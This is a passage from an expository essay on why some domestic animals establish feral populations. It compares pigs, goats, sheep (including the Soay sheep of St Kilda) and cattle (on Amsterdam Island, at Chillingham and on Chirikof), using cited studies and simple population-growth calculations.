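Piglets are the pigs most vulnerable to cold. They are born with little hair, less than 2% body fat and none of the brown fat that many newborn mammals burn for warmth. The nest makes up for much of this. *Behavioural observations of peri-parturient sows and the development of alternative farrowing accommodation* (Arey, 1997) reviews Swedish work in which domestic sows kept outdoors gathered more nest material in winter than in summer. The temperature inside their nests stayed the same while the air outside ranged from 7°C down to −17°C. Feral sows in South Carolina, where July averages 27°C, made only shallow scrapes with some pine needles.

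A nest does not fully protect piglets from the cold. At Savannah River, piglets born in the colder months seemed to survive less well, although the survival estimates for the colder and warmer months overlapped. Sows there still give birth mostly between December and April.

Drought affects births as well as survival. Mellish and colleagues note that Texas pigs bear fewer young in droughts, when food is scarce. They also note that the pigs crowd around the remaining water, where people can kill them more easily. Fewer litters hurt a pig population badly because its growth depends on replacing adults quickly.

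The minimum rainfall feral pigs need is less certain. Texas A&M's 2012 habitat map excludes land with less than 20 inches (about 510 mm) of rain a year, except along creeks, but the mapmakers assumed this limit and did not test it. El Paso County, in the desert at the state's western tip, was the only Texas county without feral pigs in 2019, but one county is weak evidence. Mellish and colleagues took some of their breeding data from pigs in the Chihuahuan Desert of Texas, so desert with a reliable water source can evidently support pigs. It is unclear whether they could last there without creeks, stock tanks and crops.

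### Domestic sows in semi-natural enclosures

Building warm nests can help a feral herd only if breeding has not removed the behaviour. Several experiments tested whether it had by giving farm pigs room to behave freely.

For *The behaviour of pigs in a semi-natural environment* (1989), Stolba and Wood-Gush kept domestic pigs in an enclosure near Edinburgh that included woodland and bog. Over three and a half years they watched 13 groups, each typically with a boar, four sows and two younger animals. The pigs showed most of the behaviour of European wild boar.

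The sow's nesting behaviour has survived domestication in detail. Arey describes how a sow leaves her group a day or two before giving birth and searches for a site for four to six hours, sometimes walking 6.5 km. She roots out a hollow, lines it with grass, leaves and twigs, and builds up the rim with branches. Of 100 nests in one study, 89 had shelter on at least one side. In another study, all 49 nests held enough material to cover the piglets completely. Around the time of birth, the sow may attack other sows that come too close. She spends about 90% of the two days after giving birth in the nest, and suckles her piglets for 9 to 17 weeks.

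Farm sows can nest in the woods without experience from an earlier litter, though many will use a shelter if one is available. Jensen et al. (1993), in *Nestbuilding in Free-Ranging Domestic Sows*, observed nine sows of ordinary commercial breeds in a 12.5-hectare enclosure before their first births. Seven went off alone to look for a nest site. Four gave birth in the forest and the other five in sheds.

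Andersson (2000), in *Domestication Effects on Behaviour*, compared domestic pigs with half-wild ones. All had domestic mothers and the same upbringing, so the differences were probably genetic. Seven sows of each type built nests in the same way. The half-wild sows moved about more and ended more nursing bouts themselves. Domestic sows let their piglets massage the udder for longer after feeding. Andersson interprets this as greater investment in the current litter by animals that people had fed and protected.

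Domestication had also changed foraging slightly. Eight domestic pigs and eight of Andersson's half-wild pigs searched a maze with six food buckets, which were separated by barriers in every second session. The domestic pigs stayed longer at each bucket and crossed fewer barriers, but ate about as much as the half-wild pigs. Both types spent less time at a bucket when they returned to it, as an efficient forager should when food is running out. The half-wild pigs probably fell between domestic pigs and true wild boar, so the comparison may understate the effects of domestication.

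These studies are good evidence that domestic pigs keep the behaviour they need to rear young outdoors. They are less informative about whether pigs can find enough food to survive the winter, because people fed the pigs in the Edinburgh and Andersson experiments. Feral herds are better evidence that many can.

### Crossing with wild boar

Purely domestic pigs can establish feral populations. The Savannah River herd began with domestic pigs released after the government took over the land in 1950, and wild boar and hybrids arrived only later. The herd has since grown to more than 5,000 despite culling. Most US populations are now also mixed, and *Variance in offspring sex ratio and maternal allocation* calls them a "hybrid swarm". Their success therefore cannot show how well purely domestic pigs would have done.

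Crossing domestic pigs with wild boar might combine useful traits from both. Gering and colleagues suspect that alleles breeders favoured for faster growth or larger litters often help in the wild, especially while a population is establishing and expanding. Chinn and colleagues attribute wild pigs' high breeding rate partly to domestic ancestry.

Litter sizes give this idea only modest support. In the early 2000s, Swedish commercial sows averaged 11 or 12 piglets, while European wild boar had four or five. Wild pigs in North America average 5.3 fetuses, much closer to the boar. Wild boar can have litters this large without recent ancestry from American farm pigs. *Reproductive performance and sex ratio adjustment of the wild boar* (Lee, 2022) found an average of 5.7 in South Korea. Pigs also first went feral in America centuries before modern commercial breeding, so they may never have had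 very large litters.

Domestic alleles for growth could raise litter size by making sows heavier, since heavier sows carry more young both in Korea and at Savannah River. But piglets of heavier sows at Savannah River seemed to survive less well, which would offset some of the gain. A fair test of the effect of domestic ancestry would compare sows with different shares of it in the same place, with the same food, and count the young that reach breeding age.

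Wild ancestry may help feral pigs survive by camouflaging their piglets. Savannah River piglets with the brown stripes of wild boar seemed to survive better than black or spotted ones, although the estimates overlapped. But domestic coat colours remain common among feral pigs on Pacific islands. Gering and colleagues suggest that selection there either favours these colours or has stopped removing them. The second explanation would make sense on islands where few predators hunt piglets by sight.

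## Goats and sheep released in similar places

Goats and sheep allow a closer comparison than pigs and rabbits do. Gering and colleagues note that people domesticated both about 10,000 years ago. Both are cud-chewing animals of similar size that usually live in groups, and sailors and settlers left both on islands as a supply of meat. Farmers in mainland Australia have kept far more sheep than goats. Yet feral sheep are not a widespread pest there, while western New South Wales alone had an estimated 4.9 million feral goats in 2020.

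The absence of predators is a common but only partial explanation for where feral sheep last. Goats also do better without predators, and people are more likely to round up a stray sheep than a stray goat.

### Food, cliffs and water

Sheep mainly graze on grass and low herbs, while goats also browse the leaves and twigs of shrubs and trees. Goats can also eat capeweed, which is toxic to most livestock. When drought or winter stops grass growing, goats still have food that sheep mostly leave alone. Bush Heritage Australia's *The problem with goats* attributes their success in rocky, semi-arid country partly to this varied diet. The advantage depends on having shrubs to eat, so it should matter less on a grass-covered island.

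Some sheep climb well, as goats do. The Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of islands off north-west Scotland, run to the cliffs when frightened. Islanders who caught 107 of them in the 1930s had to lower them by rope or carry them on their bodies, according to the National Trust for Scotland's *Soay sheep*. Steep ground protects an animal only from predators that cannot follow it, and some places have no steep ground, including Sable Island, a sandbar where the goats died out.

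Goats can live with few sources of water. Omogbeme, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Activity May Not Reflect the Numbers*, monitored dingoes on six properties in a part of Western Australia that gets 215 to 345 mm of rain a year. Unmanaged goats lived on two of the properties, each of which covered more than 1,000 km² and had fewer than ten working bores. Two cattle properties had 40 or more. Most stations in the area once ran sheep, so water seems unlikely to explain why goats went feral there and sheep did not.

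### Litter size and tolerance of losses

Goats and sheep differ more clearly in how fast they breed. Female goats breed in their first year, can breed twice a year and quite often bear twins or triplets, according to Bush Heritage Australia. *A phenotype-based ageing clock that reflects development rather than senescence* reports that Soay ewes give birth once a year, in spring, and that only about 13% of litters are twins.

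The growth-rate model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, without predators, 80% of adults and half of all young survive each year in both species. A ewe that has twins as often as a Soay ewe bears 1.13 lambs a year. Suppose also, for illustration, that a goat in good conditions has 1.5 kids per litter and three litters every two years. If predators remove the same share of every age group, growth stops when that share reaches 1 − 1 ÷ λ, the same threshold as for culling pigs.

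| Illustrative case | Daughters per female per year | λ without predators | Yearly loss that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 0.565 | 1.08 | 8% |
| Goats | 1.125 | 1.36 | 27% |

With equal survival, the goats can lose more than three times as large a share to predators as the sheep can. The real gap may be smaller, because many farm breeds of sheep have twins more often than Soays do, at least when well fed, and goats in poor country won't breed at the rate assumed here.

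### Losses in unguarded flocks

Sheep respond to danger by bunching together and running, which is why a dog can herd them. Goats are more likely to head for rocks. Comparing guarded and unguarded flocks is one way to judge how well sheep defend themselves. *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* reviews several such comparisons. In Greece, wolf attacks on sheep were only 21% as severe where herders were present. In another study, herders roughly halved the risk from coyotes, pumas and black bears. Guard dogs also reduced losses, particularly in fenced flocks.

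The Greek figure means that unguarded sheep suffered nearly five times as much as guarded ones. If wolves killed 5% of a guarded flock each year, and the same ratio applied to yearly losses, they would kill about 24% of an unguarded flock. In the example above, the guarded flock would still grow by about 3% a year, while the unguarded flock would shrink by about 18%. A goat herd with the same 24% loss would grow by about 4%. Litter size alone could therefore let goats persist where sheep die out, even if goats were no better at escaping wolves.

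Predators have also affected where Australians can farm sheep. *Influence of dingoes on sheep distribution in Australia* (Allen and West, 2013) found that sheep now live almost entirely inside areas that farmers have fenced against dingoes. A barrier fence more than 5,400 km long protects the southern pastoral country. Even so, wild dogs (dingoes, feral domestic dogs and their hybrids) cost the lamb and wool industries an estimated 22 to 27 million Australian dollars a year, according to *Sensor-Based Detection of Predator Influence on Livestock*.

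Allen and West conclude that dingoes contributed substantially to the industry's contraction. Causation may partly run the other way, because graziers have less reason to pay for dingo control when wool and meat earn less. Farmed flocks are also an imperfect guide to feral ones. Losses may make sheep unprofitable to farm long before those losses would wipe out a feral flock. But farmed sheep also benefit from shearing, veterinary care and dingo control, which a feral flock would not reliably receive.

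### The Soay sheep of St Kilda

The best-studied feral sheep are the Soays of Hirta, the main island of St Kilda. The breed has changed little since early farming and descends from the first sheep that people brought to the British Isles in the Bronze Age. *Inbreeding depression by environment interactions in a free-living mammal population* reports that Soays crossed with another breed, the Dunface, in the nineteenth century, which makes them exoferal. National Trust for Scotland's *St Kilda sheep review underway* (2026) describes Soays as free of genes from modern breeds, which can be true only if the Dunface, an old Scottish type, does not count as modern.

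Soay sheep lived unmanaged on Soay, a steep island of 99 hectares, for perhaps two or three thousand years. The people of nearby Hirta left in 1930. The Marquess of Bute bought St Kilda the following year and wanted a flock on the empty island, so 107 sheep that the islanders caught on Soay were moved to Hirta in 1932 or 1934 (accounts differ). Nobody has managed the flock since. Hirta has no predators or competing grazers, so most of the sheep that die do so from lack of food, weakened further by gut parasites.

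Researchers have counted the flock in most years since 1952, and since 1985 they have followed individual sheep around Village Bay, where about a third of the animals live. Pilkington, Bal and colleagues (2024), in *Annual Report 2023*, give a count of 1,854 sheep in August 2023, or nearly three per hectare. Numbers change sharply from year to year:

| August count | Sheep on Hirta | λ from the year before |
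|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,379 | – |
| 2021 | 2,132 | 1.55 |
| 2022 | 1,700 | 0.80 |
| 2023 | 1,854 | 1.09 |

The St Kilda Soay Sheep Project (2024) calculated the 2021 increase as 54.6%, which must be close to the limit for an animal that usually bears one lamb at a time. If the 1,379 sheep of 2020 had the same mix of ages and sexes as the 2023 flock, and 95% survived the winter, about 870 would have been females old enough to lamb. The flock would have needed about 820 surviving lambs, nearly one per female, to reach 2,132 by August.

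St Kilda's Soay sheep have had larger crashes than the decline in 2022. The flock has shrunk by up to 70% in a year, according to the St Kilda Soay Sheep Project's *Population Ecology*.

### Why the flock crashes and recovers

Nearly all mature Soay ewes conceive every year, however crowded the island is. The St Kilda Soay Sheep Project's *History* explains that a single lambing season can therefore raise numbers well above what the winter pasture can feed. More than 80% of deaths occur between December and April.

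Researchers needed several models to work out when the sheep population would crash. In the first, from 1992, sheep competed for food and died when there were too many. It matched the early rises and falls in numbers but became less accurate as the study went on. A 1998 version added weather and showed that a crash needs both high numbers and a bad winter. A third model, from 2001, separated males from females and young from old, because these groups respond differently. Lambs and males are the most vulnerable, so a flock with many of them is more likely to crash than an equally large flock of ewes in their prime. Later work found that the timing of individual storms also affects how many sheep live until spring.

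The same differences help the flock recover. *Ageing in a variable habitat* reports that between 21% and 98% of lambs have died in their first year, depending on the year. A winter that kills almost every lamb and most of the males can leave most of the breeding ewes alive.

In the 2023 count there were 904 females and 302 males past their first summer, and 648 lambs, or about 0.72 lambs per female. The table below starts with that flock and uses illustrative death rates. One severe winter kills 25% of the older females, 60% of the older males and 95% of the lambs, then two mild winters each kill 10% of the older sheep and 25% of the lambs. The number of lambs per female stays at 0.72.

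| August count | Older females | Older males | Lambs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 904 | 302 | 648 | 1,854 |
| After the severe winter | 694 | 137 | 500 | 1,331 |
| After one mild winter | 812 | 311 | 585 | 1,708 |
| After two mild winters | 950 | 499 | 684 | 2,133 |

The severe winter has reduced the flock by 55% by spring, before the new lambs are born. After two mild winters, the flock is larger than it was at the start, with more males and lambs that the next bad winter could kill. In reality, recovery usually takes several years, because two mild winters rarely come in a row and crowding reduces survival before a crash.

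Many sheep die even in a year when the flock grows. The 2023 count found 1,854 sheep, 9% more than the 1,700 alive the previous August. Of these, 1,206 were more than a few months old and so must have been among the 1,700. If both counts were complete, about 494 sheep, or 29%, had died. This is consistent with a claim by two campaigning vets, reported in the BBC's *New call to stop rare sheep breed 'starving to death'*, that fewer than 400 sheep seldom die in a year. The vets want people to remove some sheep each year. The National Trust for Scotland is reviewing its policy of leaving the flock alone, so the sheep on Hirta may not remain unmanaged for much longer.

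The flock size at which crashes begin has also risen. Crashes used to follow summers with about 1,200 sheep or more, according to *Unpacking multi-trophic herbivore-grass-endophyte interactions*, and the flock now exceeds that number even in ordinary years. Pilkington and colleagues attribute the long-term increase to warmer summers, which produce more plant growth. The sheep have also become smaller on average. The island has become windier over the same period, which by itself would have reduced survival.

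A flock can repeatedly lose half or more of its members and still sustain itself, as the sheep on Hirta have, as long as good years follow and enough ewes survive. Because recovery depends on ewes, predators that killed them every year would make it harder. A steady extra loss might do more harm than an occasional crash several times as large.

### Wool breeds on islands

Soays are weak evidence about how a modern breed would do in the wild. They are small and hardy, and they shed their wool, whereas most farm sheep must be shorn. They have also had thousands of years of natural selection on a harsh island. The 107 founders on Hirta came from a population that was already feral, so their success does not show that sheep can go straight from a farm to the wild.

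Campbell Island, south of New Zealand, is a better test. Farmers stocked it with sheep from the 1890s, mainly Merinos (a fine-wool breed) and Merino crosses. When the farm failed in 1931, they left more than 4,000 sheep behind. Hindustan Times' *In 1931, more than 4,000 sheep were left on Campbell Island* (2026) reports that the unshorn flock recovered from an initial decline and came to breed earlier and grow less wool than farm sheep. The flock lasted for decades, until people removed it.

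Other wool sheep have also gone feral. On Santa Cruz Island, off California, most of the sheep became feral as ranching declined in the twentieth century. Their ancestors were probably Merinos or similar breeds. On Hog Island, off Virginia, storms drove out the residents in the 1930s and 1940s, and the partly Merino sheep they left behind went feral. Some flocks can therefore survive the handicap of a heavy fleece, at least in those climates. However, these sheep came from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century stock, and breeders have since selected many sheep more intensively.

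Large founding flocks may have helped the sheep establish feral populations. A flock of 4,000, or even 107, is much less likely to die out by bad luck than a handful of strays. A large flock also varies more in wool, health and breeding season, so a hard first winter is less likely to kill every animal suited to the place.

### Do feral sheep need predator-free land?

Clout and Russell give a total of more than 30 places with feral sheep, which seems to contradict the idea that sheep rarely persist, but the total alone does not separate islands from mainland. The sheep described so far lived on Hirta, Soay, Campbell Island, Santa Cruz and Hog Island. St Kilda's third flock, on Boreray, and the Soays on Lundy, off south-west England, bring the list to seven places, all of them islands. None had wolves, coyotes or dingoes when the sheep began living there without farmers. Seven well-known cases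 cannot show what proportion of all feral flocks live on islands without these predators, but they are enough to reject the claim that sheep rarely persist anywhere. It is still plausible that sheep rarely persist unguarded among large predators.

Islands differ from the mainland in other ways. Sheep cannot leave, neighbours cannot easily collect them, and people notice and name an isolated flock. A few feral sheep in mainland hills may go unrecorded because people take them for strays. The pattern fits the predator explanation, but it would also appear if sheep survived equally well on the mainland and farmers kept catching them.

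Sheep can live with predators, since wild sheep in Asia and North America share their ranges with wolves. Biologists generally regard the European mouflon as the descendant of early domestic sheep that went wild on Corsica and Sardinia. Hunters later released it across mainland Europe, where many herds lasted through decades when wolves were absent. Some herds in Germany disappeared after wolves returned. Mouflon resemble wild sheep much more than Merinos do, so their losses suggest that a farm breed would struggle too. A flock from an ordinary farm breed that bred unguarded for decades alongside wolves, coyotes or dingoes would be convincing evidence against this.

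Goats also do better where predators are scarce. Bush Heritage Australia notes that they are most abundant where land managers control the top predator. Dingoes often eat feral goats and can reduce their numbers. Surveys on either side of the dingo fence between New South Wales and South Australia found goats on the New South Wales side but not on the South Australian side, where dingoes are common. More rainwater runs onto the plains on the New South Wales side, so the fence may not be the only cause. Predation probably limits both goats and sheep, but goats less severely.

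### Places where goats lasted and sheep did not

The Western Australian properties allow a nearly direct comparison between goats and sheep, because people kept sheep in the district and only goats remain there without management. Omogbeme and colleagues take two dingoes per 100 km² as the highest density compatible with small livestock. Only one of the six properties averaged less than that in the first year, and none did in the second. The goats therefore lived with more dingoes than sheep farmers would want, although people were baiting and shooting dingoes on both goat properties. Two years is too short to show whether those herds could sustain themselves.

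The absence of sheep also does not show that dingoes killed them. Station owners in the district had changed the kind and number of livestock they kept, and any sheep they sold could not have gone feral there. The same study included a conservation park that people had cleared of livestock more than 20 years earlier. Some feral cattle remained there, but no sheep were recorded. Cattle are harder than sheep for dingoes to kill, but they may also have been harder to round up.

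In Australia as a whole, goats established feral populations and sheep did not, although sheep were far more numerous. Sheep also had suitable country, because graziers supplied water and killed predators for them across the rangelands, and goats prospered as a result. Predation and slower breeding could explain why unguarded sheep failed to establish, especially outside the fences. Inside the fences, ownership may matter just as much, because a stray sheep had a fleece worth collecting, while a stray goat was worth little for a long time.

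Mainland Britain has an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 feral goats, some of them probably descended from animals that Highland families left behind during the evictions of the late eighteenth century. Sheep graze much of the same kind of country but have not formed large feral flocks. Wolves cannot be the reason, because mainland Britain has none. The most likely reason is that sheep seldom go long without an owner, since they belong to farmers who gather and shear them.

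Goats and sheep live side by side on Lundy, an island without large predators. The Lundy Field Society's *LFS Annual Report 2024* gives a March count of 295 Soay sheep and 47 goats. Wardens culled 75 sheep in September and October. If removals on that scale only just hold the flock steady, it would otherwise grow by up to a quarter each year, which suggests that people limit the number of sheep.

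## Feral cattle: small founding herds on islands and open range

The feral cattle herd on Amsterdam Island, a 55 km² volcanic island in the southern Indian Ocean, began with five animals. A farmer named Heurtin brought them from Réunion, tried to settle, and abandoned them in 1871. By about 1950 there were roughly 2,000. The feral sheep populations of Hirta and Campbell Island began with many more animals, 107 and more than 4,000 respectively.

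### Five founders on Amsterdam Island

That growth implies an average λ of about 1.08 over 79 years. The early rate was probably higher, since the herd may have filled the island well before 1950. Disease cut numbers sharply in the early 1950s, but the herd had returned to about 2,000 by 1988. To protect a native tree and the Amsterdam albatross, conservation managers fenced off part of the island and began culling. They killed the last cattle in 2010.

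*Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population* (Gautier, Micol and colleagues, 2024) compares the written record with genetic data from blood samples taken from 18 of the cattle in 1992 and 2006. The data suggest a population of about five some 22 generations before sampling, which fits the record. Gautier and colleagues note that groups of fewer than ten animals generally struggle to establish themselves.

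Cattle have an advantage at such low numbers because adults live a long time. If 90% of cows survive each year and each adds an average of 0.18 daughters that live to breed, λ is 1.08. By the method used earlier for sheep and pigs, a single cow's line then dies out with probability 0.51, compared with 0.64 for a ewe with the same λ but 80% survival. If four of the five founders were cows, the chance that all their lines would fail was about 7%. The true risk was somewhat higher, because heifers seldom calve before age two and a lone bull could have died before leaving a son.

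Five cattle in a suitable place therefore had a reasonable chance of founding a lasting herd. How often such small groups succeed is hard to estimate, because researchers mostly study the herds that survived. Rozzi and Lomolino (2017), in *Rapid Dwarfing of an Insular Mammal*, mention two more surviving populations: cattle on the Japanese island of Kuchinoshima, which descend from a few animals imported around 1900, and island mouflon in the Kerguelen archipelago, which descend from a single pair.

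### Inbreeding after a short bottleneck

On average, 33% of the genome of Amsterdam Island cattle consisted of stretches where both copies came from the same ancestor, compared with the 25% expected in the offspring of a brother and sister. Yet the cattle had slightly more genetic variety than today's Jerseys and Holsteins, two intensively bred dairy breeds.

Fast growth explains part of this. By the formula used earlier, a herd of five loses about 10% of its genetic variety per generation. At a λ of 1.08 and 5.5 years per generation, the herd grows by about half each generation, so the losses soon become small and total about 26%. A herd that stayed at five for 22 generations would lose about 90%. The measured 33% is a little above 26%, which is expected if a few bulls sired most of the early calves. Inbreeding was the same in the 2006 sample as in the 1992 sample, so it had stopped accumulating.

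The five founders were also crossbred, so they carried more genetic variety than five animals from one breed would have. About three-quarters of the herd's ancestry came from European cattle, most closely related to the Jersey. The rest came from zebu (humped cattle, also called indicine, domesticated separately in South Asia) like those of Madagascar and Mayotte. Gautier and colleagues date the crossing to about 1860, give or take 15 years.

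Inbreeding can also purge harmful alleles from a population, because animals that inherit two copies tend to die or fail to breed. This purging works best when the population stays fairly small for many generations. Gautier and colleagues found no clear sign of it in the cattle on Amsterdam Island, where some mildly harmful variants had probably become more common. Even so, observers described the cattle as in excellent health, at least on the highest ground.

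Inbreeding can still harm animals in a herd that survives. Stoffel, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Mutation load decreases with haplotype age in wild Soay sheep*, compared 4,879 sheep from a feral population that has lasted for generations. Each extra 1% of the genome in long stretches where both copies are identical, a sign of recent inbreeding, lowered the odds of surviving the first year by 12.4%. The reduction was 7.7% for medium stretches, and there was none for short ones. Long stretches were scarce in the Amsterdam Island cattle because the herd had expanded quickly.

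### Climate, and whether the cattle shrank

Amsterdam Island is remote, windy and short of fresh water, but its climate suited the founding cattle surprisingly well. Gautier and colleagues modelled how gene frequencies in 32 cattle populations vary with climate, then used the model to estimate how well cattle from each birthplace would suit the island. Cattle from Jersey were the best match. Those from Brittany and the coasts of Britain and Ireland also matched well, while tropical zebu were the worst match. Most of the herd's ancestry thus came from cattle already suited to the climate, and Heurtin may have chosen them for that reason.

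Rozzi and Lomolino had argued that the cattle adapted by becoming smaller. They estimated body mass from the foot bones of 90 adults culled in 1988 and 1989. The average was about 410 kg, compared with 553 kg for the four French breeds they thought the herd descended from. Average body mass would therefore have fallen by a quarter in 117 years, far faster than any dwarfing known from fossils of large island mammals.

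The comparison depends on the founders' ancestry. Rozzi and Lomolino gave equal weight to four breeds, two of them much larger than the Jersey, and ruled out zebu ancestry. The DNA contradicts both assumptions. Gautier and colleagues also examined 105 variants that affect height in cattle. On a standardised scale, the Amsterdam cattle scored −1.34, between Madagascar zebu (−1.47) and Jerseys (−1.01).

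The founders were probably small to begin with, so most of the case for rapid evolved dwarfing no longer holds. Some shrinkage is still possible, because a three-to-one mix of Jersey and zebu should score about −1.1, but with only five founders the difference could be due to chance. The cows also averaged 293 kg, compared with about 375 kg for Jerseys, and poor feeding or inbreeding may have contributed.

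### Chillingham: three centuries of inbreeding, with hay

The white cattle of Chillingham Park in northern England have been inbred for much longer. The first written record of them dates from 1646, but they may have lived there earlier, and no outside cattle seem to have joined them for at least 300 years. In the winter of 1947 the herd fell from 33 animals to 13.

In *A viable herd of genetically uniform cattle*, Visscher, Smith and colleagues (2001) tested 13 dead animals at 25 genetic markers that normally vary in cattle. Every animal they could test was identical at 24 of the markers. They estimated that the herd had lost variety as fast as an ideal population of eight. At that rate, (1 − 1/16)⁶⁷, or about 1.3%, of the original variety would remain after 67 generations. In *Inbreeding and purging at the genomic Level*, Williams, Hall and colleagues (2015) used a much denser set of markers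 and found that 9.1% still varied, compared with 62–90% in commercial breeds. The variable markers lay in clusters, and many animals carried two different versions there. Calves with two identical copies of those regions may do worse, which would keep both versions in the herd.

Visscher and colleagues conclude that the herd has purged its harmful alleles. They cite records that show no fall in fertility, but fertility may already have been low when the records began. In *The use of cattle Bos taurus for restoring and maintaining holarctic landscapes*, Hall and Bunce (2019) report that the bulls have very poor semen and that each adult cow bore only 0.42 calves a year between 1945 and 2009. The herd took 26 years to grow from 13 to 50, or about 5% a year. Hall and Bunce's model, which projects growth from birth and death rates, gives a lower average of 1.2% a year (λ = 1.012) for 1947 to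 2009.

A herd that grows so slowly cannot easily replace its losses, and people have helped this one a good deal. It gets hay every winter. After six nursing cows died in 1980, apparently from a lack of magnesium, managers spread magnesian limestone on the pasture for more than two decades. They have also drained wet ground to reduce liver fluke, removed a competing flock of sheep and set up a reserve herd in Scotland. They do not castrate the bulls, and they cull for the welfare of individual animals. Chillingham is good evidence that a herd can survive extreme inbreeding, though weak evidence that it could do so without help.

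A herd of 15 to 20 cattle on Swona, an island in Orkney, has been feral since the 1970s and fends for itself, with only washed-up seaweed to eat in winter. It numbered 17 in January 2017. Swona carries 40 to 88 kg of cattle per hectare, compared with 223 kg at Chillingham. Without hay, the Chillingham herd would therefore probably have to be much smaller, which would make it more vulnerable to chance events.

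### Chirikof: a cold island with several introductions

Chirikof Island lies in the Gulf of Alaska, 61 km from the nearest land. Russian colonists set up an outpost there in 1798 and probably brought the first cattle. Decker, Taylor and colleagues tested ten of the present animals and found evidence of at least three introductions (*Origins of cattle on Chirikof Island, Alaska, elucidated from genome-wide SNP genotypes*, 2016). About half the ancestry resembles the Hereford, a British beef breed, and more than a third resembles the Yakut cattle of Siberia. The Herefords arrived, on average, only about 40 years before the study, so we cannot use this herd to determine how few founders are enough to establish a feral population.

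The herd on Chirikof Island shows how a hard winter affects feral cattle. Yakut cattle tolerate cold, and the island is milder than mainland Alaska, but Hakai Magazine's *The Republic of Cows* reports that a biologist who flew over it after the long winter of 1998–99 counted 600 to 800 live cattle and 200 to 250 dead ones. The dead cattle, which had probably starved, made up 20–29% of the herd. By 2016 the herd had grown to more than 2,000, or by roughly 6% a year. Decker and colleagues looked for genes that natural selection had favoured on the island, but their sample of ten animals was too small for a firm answer.

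### Cattle among wolves and jaguars

None of these herds lives with large predators. On Kodiak, a large island north-east of Chirikof, brown bears killed so many cattle that ranchers shot about 200 bears between 1953 and 1963. Feral cattle might therefore seem to need islands without predators, as feral sheep perhaps do.

The history of the Americas shows that large predators alone don't prevent cattle from going feral. Columbus landed cattle in the Caribbean in 1493, and Spanish colonists later took them to the mainland. On the pampas, the grasslands around the Río de la Plata, escaped and abandoned cattle multiplied within the range of pumas and jaguars. Colonial writers put the herds in the tens of millions, which is little better than a guess, though traders shipped enormous numbers of hides. The ancestors of the Texas longhorn increased in country with wolves, pumas and black bears.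 Repeated imports gave both populations many founders, so neither shows how few cattle can start a feral population.

The reason is which animals die, not fast breeding. If predators took the same share of every age group, the example herd with a λ of 1.08 would stop growing at a yearly loss of about 7%, slightly less than the example sheep could withstand. The table uses the same herd, in which 90% of cows survive without predation.

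| Adult cows that predators kill each year | λ if predators take no calves | Share of calves they could also take before the herd shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 44% |
| 5% | 1.04 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.99 | None; the herd is already shrinking |

Wolves and pumas kill mostly calves because a full-grown cow is dangerous prey, whereas a ewe is easy prey at any age. A cattle herd can withstand the loss of many calves because its growth depends most on the survival of adult cows. Large size offers less protection against brown bears, which can kill adult cows, and this may be why Kodiak's ranchers fared so badly.

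Horns and group defence probably helped save calves. Both Longhorn cows and bulls have long horns, and cattle often bunch together and face a wolf or dog instead of running. On Amsterdam Island, related cows and their young formed lasting groups, and observers called the animals fierce although only people hunted them. It is hard to say how much either trait contributed in Texas, because the cattle were also large and hardy, and the cows calved without help. A modern double-muscled breed, whose cows often need surgery to give birth, would have failed there even with horns.

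Mild winters were another advantage. Snow seldom lies for long on the pampas or in southern Texas, so cattle can graze all year. After ranchers moved cattle to the northern Great Plains, the winter of 1886–87 killed a large share of those on the open range.

Longhorns, like the Amsterdam herd, had both European and zebu ancestry. Gering and colleagues think this mixture helped the cattle adapt to feral life in the Americas. That is plausible in Texas, where zebu alleles could have improved tolerance of heat and drought. But Chirikof's cattle have thrived without zebu ancestry, and on Amsterdam, zebu ancestry suited the climate less well than European ancestry did. Mixing may have helped the Amsterdam herd mainly by adding genetic diversity to a tiny group of founders.

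### Why so few mainland herds remain

People removed the large mainland herds because the cattle were valuable. On the pampas, licensed parties of horsemen killed them for hides and tallow, and ranchers later claimed and fenced in the rest. In Texas, round-ups after the Civil War supplied beef to northern cities, and barbed wire closed the open range within a few decades. Wolves and jaguars had lived alongside these cattle for generations without wiping them out.

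Islands are therefore less necessary than a list of today's feral cattle suggests. Herds last where catching the animals costs more than they are worth, and remote islands are the clearest example. One man who tried to clear Chirikof flew out only three live calves and 25 carcasses in nearly two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Time's Running Out for Wily Alaskan Cattle*. The US government dropped its own plans to remove the cattle because the 2016 federal budget barred spending on it, according to Juneau Empire's *Federal officials end plans for Alaska island feral cattle*. But feral cattle can also live in less remote places. *The genome landscape of Hong Kong feral cattle* reports about 1,000 in that city's urban environments.

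## Camels, donkeys, water buffalo and banteng in Australia

People rounded up most of the feral cattle on the American mainland because their hides and beef were valuable. Australia's camels and donkeys, by contrast, went feral because motor transport had made them nearly worthless. The British stocked their settlements in northern Australia with water buffalo and banteng (a South-East Asian cattle species with both wild and domesticated populations), and these animals went feral when the British abandoned the settlements.

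The first camel arrived from the Canary Islands in 1840, according to National Geographic. Ninti One's *Managing the impacts of feral camels across remote Australia* (2013) puts imports between 1880 and 1907 at 20,000 camels, used for riding, carrying loads and pulling wagons. Donkeys arrived from 1866 and did similar work, especially in the Kimberley region of the north-west, where native plants poisoned horses. Owners turned both loose as trucks replaced them in the 1920s and 1930s.

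Between 1824 and 1849, the British shipped about 80 buffalo from Timor and nearby islands to Melville Island and the Cobourg Peninsula, on the Northern Territory coast. In 1849 they also shipped about 20 banteng, probably from Bali, to Port Essington, a military outpost on the peninsula that the garrison left that same year.

| Animal | Founders | What freed them | Best estimate and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|
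| Camels | An unknown share of some 20,000 imports and their young | Motor transport | About 300,000 in 2013, from aerial surveys of 13% of the range |
| Donkeys | Unknown, probably thousands | Motor transport | No reliable national figure |
| Water buffalo | About 80 | Abandoned settlements | About 161,000 in 2019, from average density multiplied by area |
| Banteng | About 20 | Abandoned settlement | Roughly 8,000 to 10,000 in the mid-2000s, for the Cobourg Peninsula |

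Australia had no wild relatives of any of these animals, so crossing with wild stock cannot explain their success, though it might explain that of some feral pigs.

### How a million camels became 300,000

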